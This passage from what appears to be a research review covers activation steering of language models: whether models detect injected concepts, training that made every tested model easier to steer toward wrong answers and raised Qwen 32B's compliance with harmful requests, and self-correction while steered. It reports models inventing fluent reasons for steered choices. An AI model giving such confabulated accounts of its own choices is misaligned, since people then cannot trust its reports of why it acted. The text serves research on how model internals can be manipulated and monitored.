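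Neither a vector for a different word nor the right vector added after the filled-in reply had this effect, so the model apparently checks the word against its activations from before the reply. This is the best evidence that steering can insert something a model treats as its own intention, though what it inserted here was only one word. The invented reasons also show that a model can fluently explain a steered choice without access to its real cause.

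The effect was greatest at a layer just over halfway through the model. Adding the vector at the layer where Opus 4.1 best detected injected thoughts didn't produce the effect. Whether content seems foreign or intended can depend on where the researcher adds the vector, so it is an odd basis for deciding whether a trait belongs to the model.

### Training models to recognise steering

A model that reliably noticed steering might be able to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune seven open models to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it. In a quarter of the training examples, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. Others contained random vectors or no injection, and in both cases the models had to report that no concept had been injected. On 121 new concepts, the best model detected 95.5 per cent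 of injections and named 71.2 per cent correctly. No model reported an injection when there was none.

They then steered five of the models towards plausible wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table shows how often a model gave the wrong answer it was steered towards.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered answer before training | Steered answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
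| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after it was trained to recognise steering. Part of this effect comes from better fluency under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't be the wrong answer the vector promoted, whereas the trained model stayed readable and gave that answer. The training also did some general damage. Even without steering, Qwen 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 per cent.

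The detector was narrower than the term "awareness" suggests. It worked on vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as a difference of averages, and missed nearly all of those built by methods that gave other directions. Gemma's later layers gradually rotated different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which the model then reported as a detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that this report doesn't feed back into the computation to cancel the vector, so the model can describe the steering and still follow it.

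### Correcting course while steered

Models sometimes resist steering without being trained to. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one reply, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about standing, sitting and lying positions, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to optics.

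When steered, Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4 per cent of its replies and improved in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1 per cent. There were no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate of successful correction to 14.8 per cent.

The off-topic text alone can prompt a restart, without the model detecting the vector, because the unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one when given the same off-topic openings. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, since the vector is still on. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of steered continuations, which averaged 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 when the model continued from its own correction. On-topic text therefore seems to account for about half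 of the recovery. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the model's own corrections, however, because the researchers chose replies in which the correction had worked.

Some evidence suggests that components inside the model contribute to self-correction. Zeroing 26 learned components linked to it reduced successful corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random components didn't reduce them. But even in the best case, the steered model failed to correct itself far more often than it succeeded.

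### What noticing says about the trait

When a model reports an added concept as foreign, or stops to correct its effects, the concept probably hasn't merged with the rest of what the model was doing. This is evidence against a settled disposition, but not decisive evidence. People can notice that they are unusually irritable and still snap at someone, and the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained recognised steering and still gave the wrong answers. Noticing a tendency is better evidence of whether it seems foreign to the model than of whether it controls the model's behaviour.

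A model's failure to notice steering is even weaker evidence that it has acquired a trait. Opus 4.1 missed most injected concepts, and it reported strong random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even though they contain no trait to acquire. A steered model may also say nothing because it was trained in a way that makes denial more likely, because the vector is weak, or because nobody explained what to look for.

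All these tests used concepts unrelated to the conversation, which presumably makes them easier to notice. A model might miss an altruism vector in a dictator game because generous thoughts are normal there. Lindsey's filled-in replies suggest a more useful test. A researcher could write a $55 gift into the model's answer, with the altruism vector, an unrelated vector or no vector applied beforehand, and ask whether the model meant to give that much. If the model said yes only with the altruism vector, and then gave a similar amount in a game where it chose freely, the vector would be affecting both what the model does and what it accepts as its own choice.
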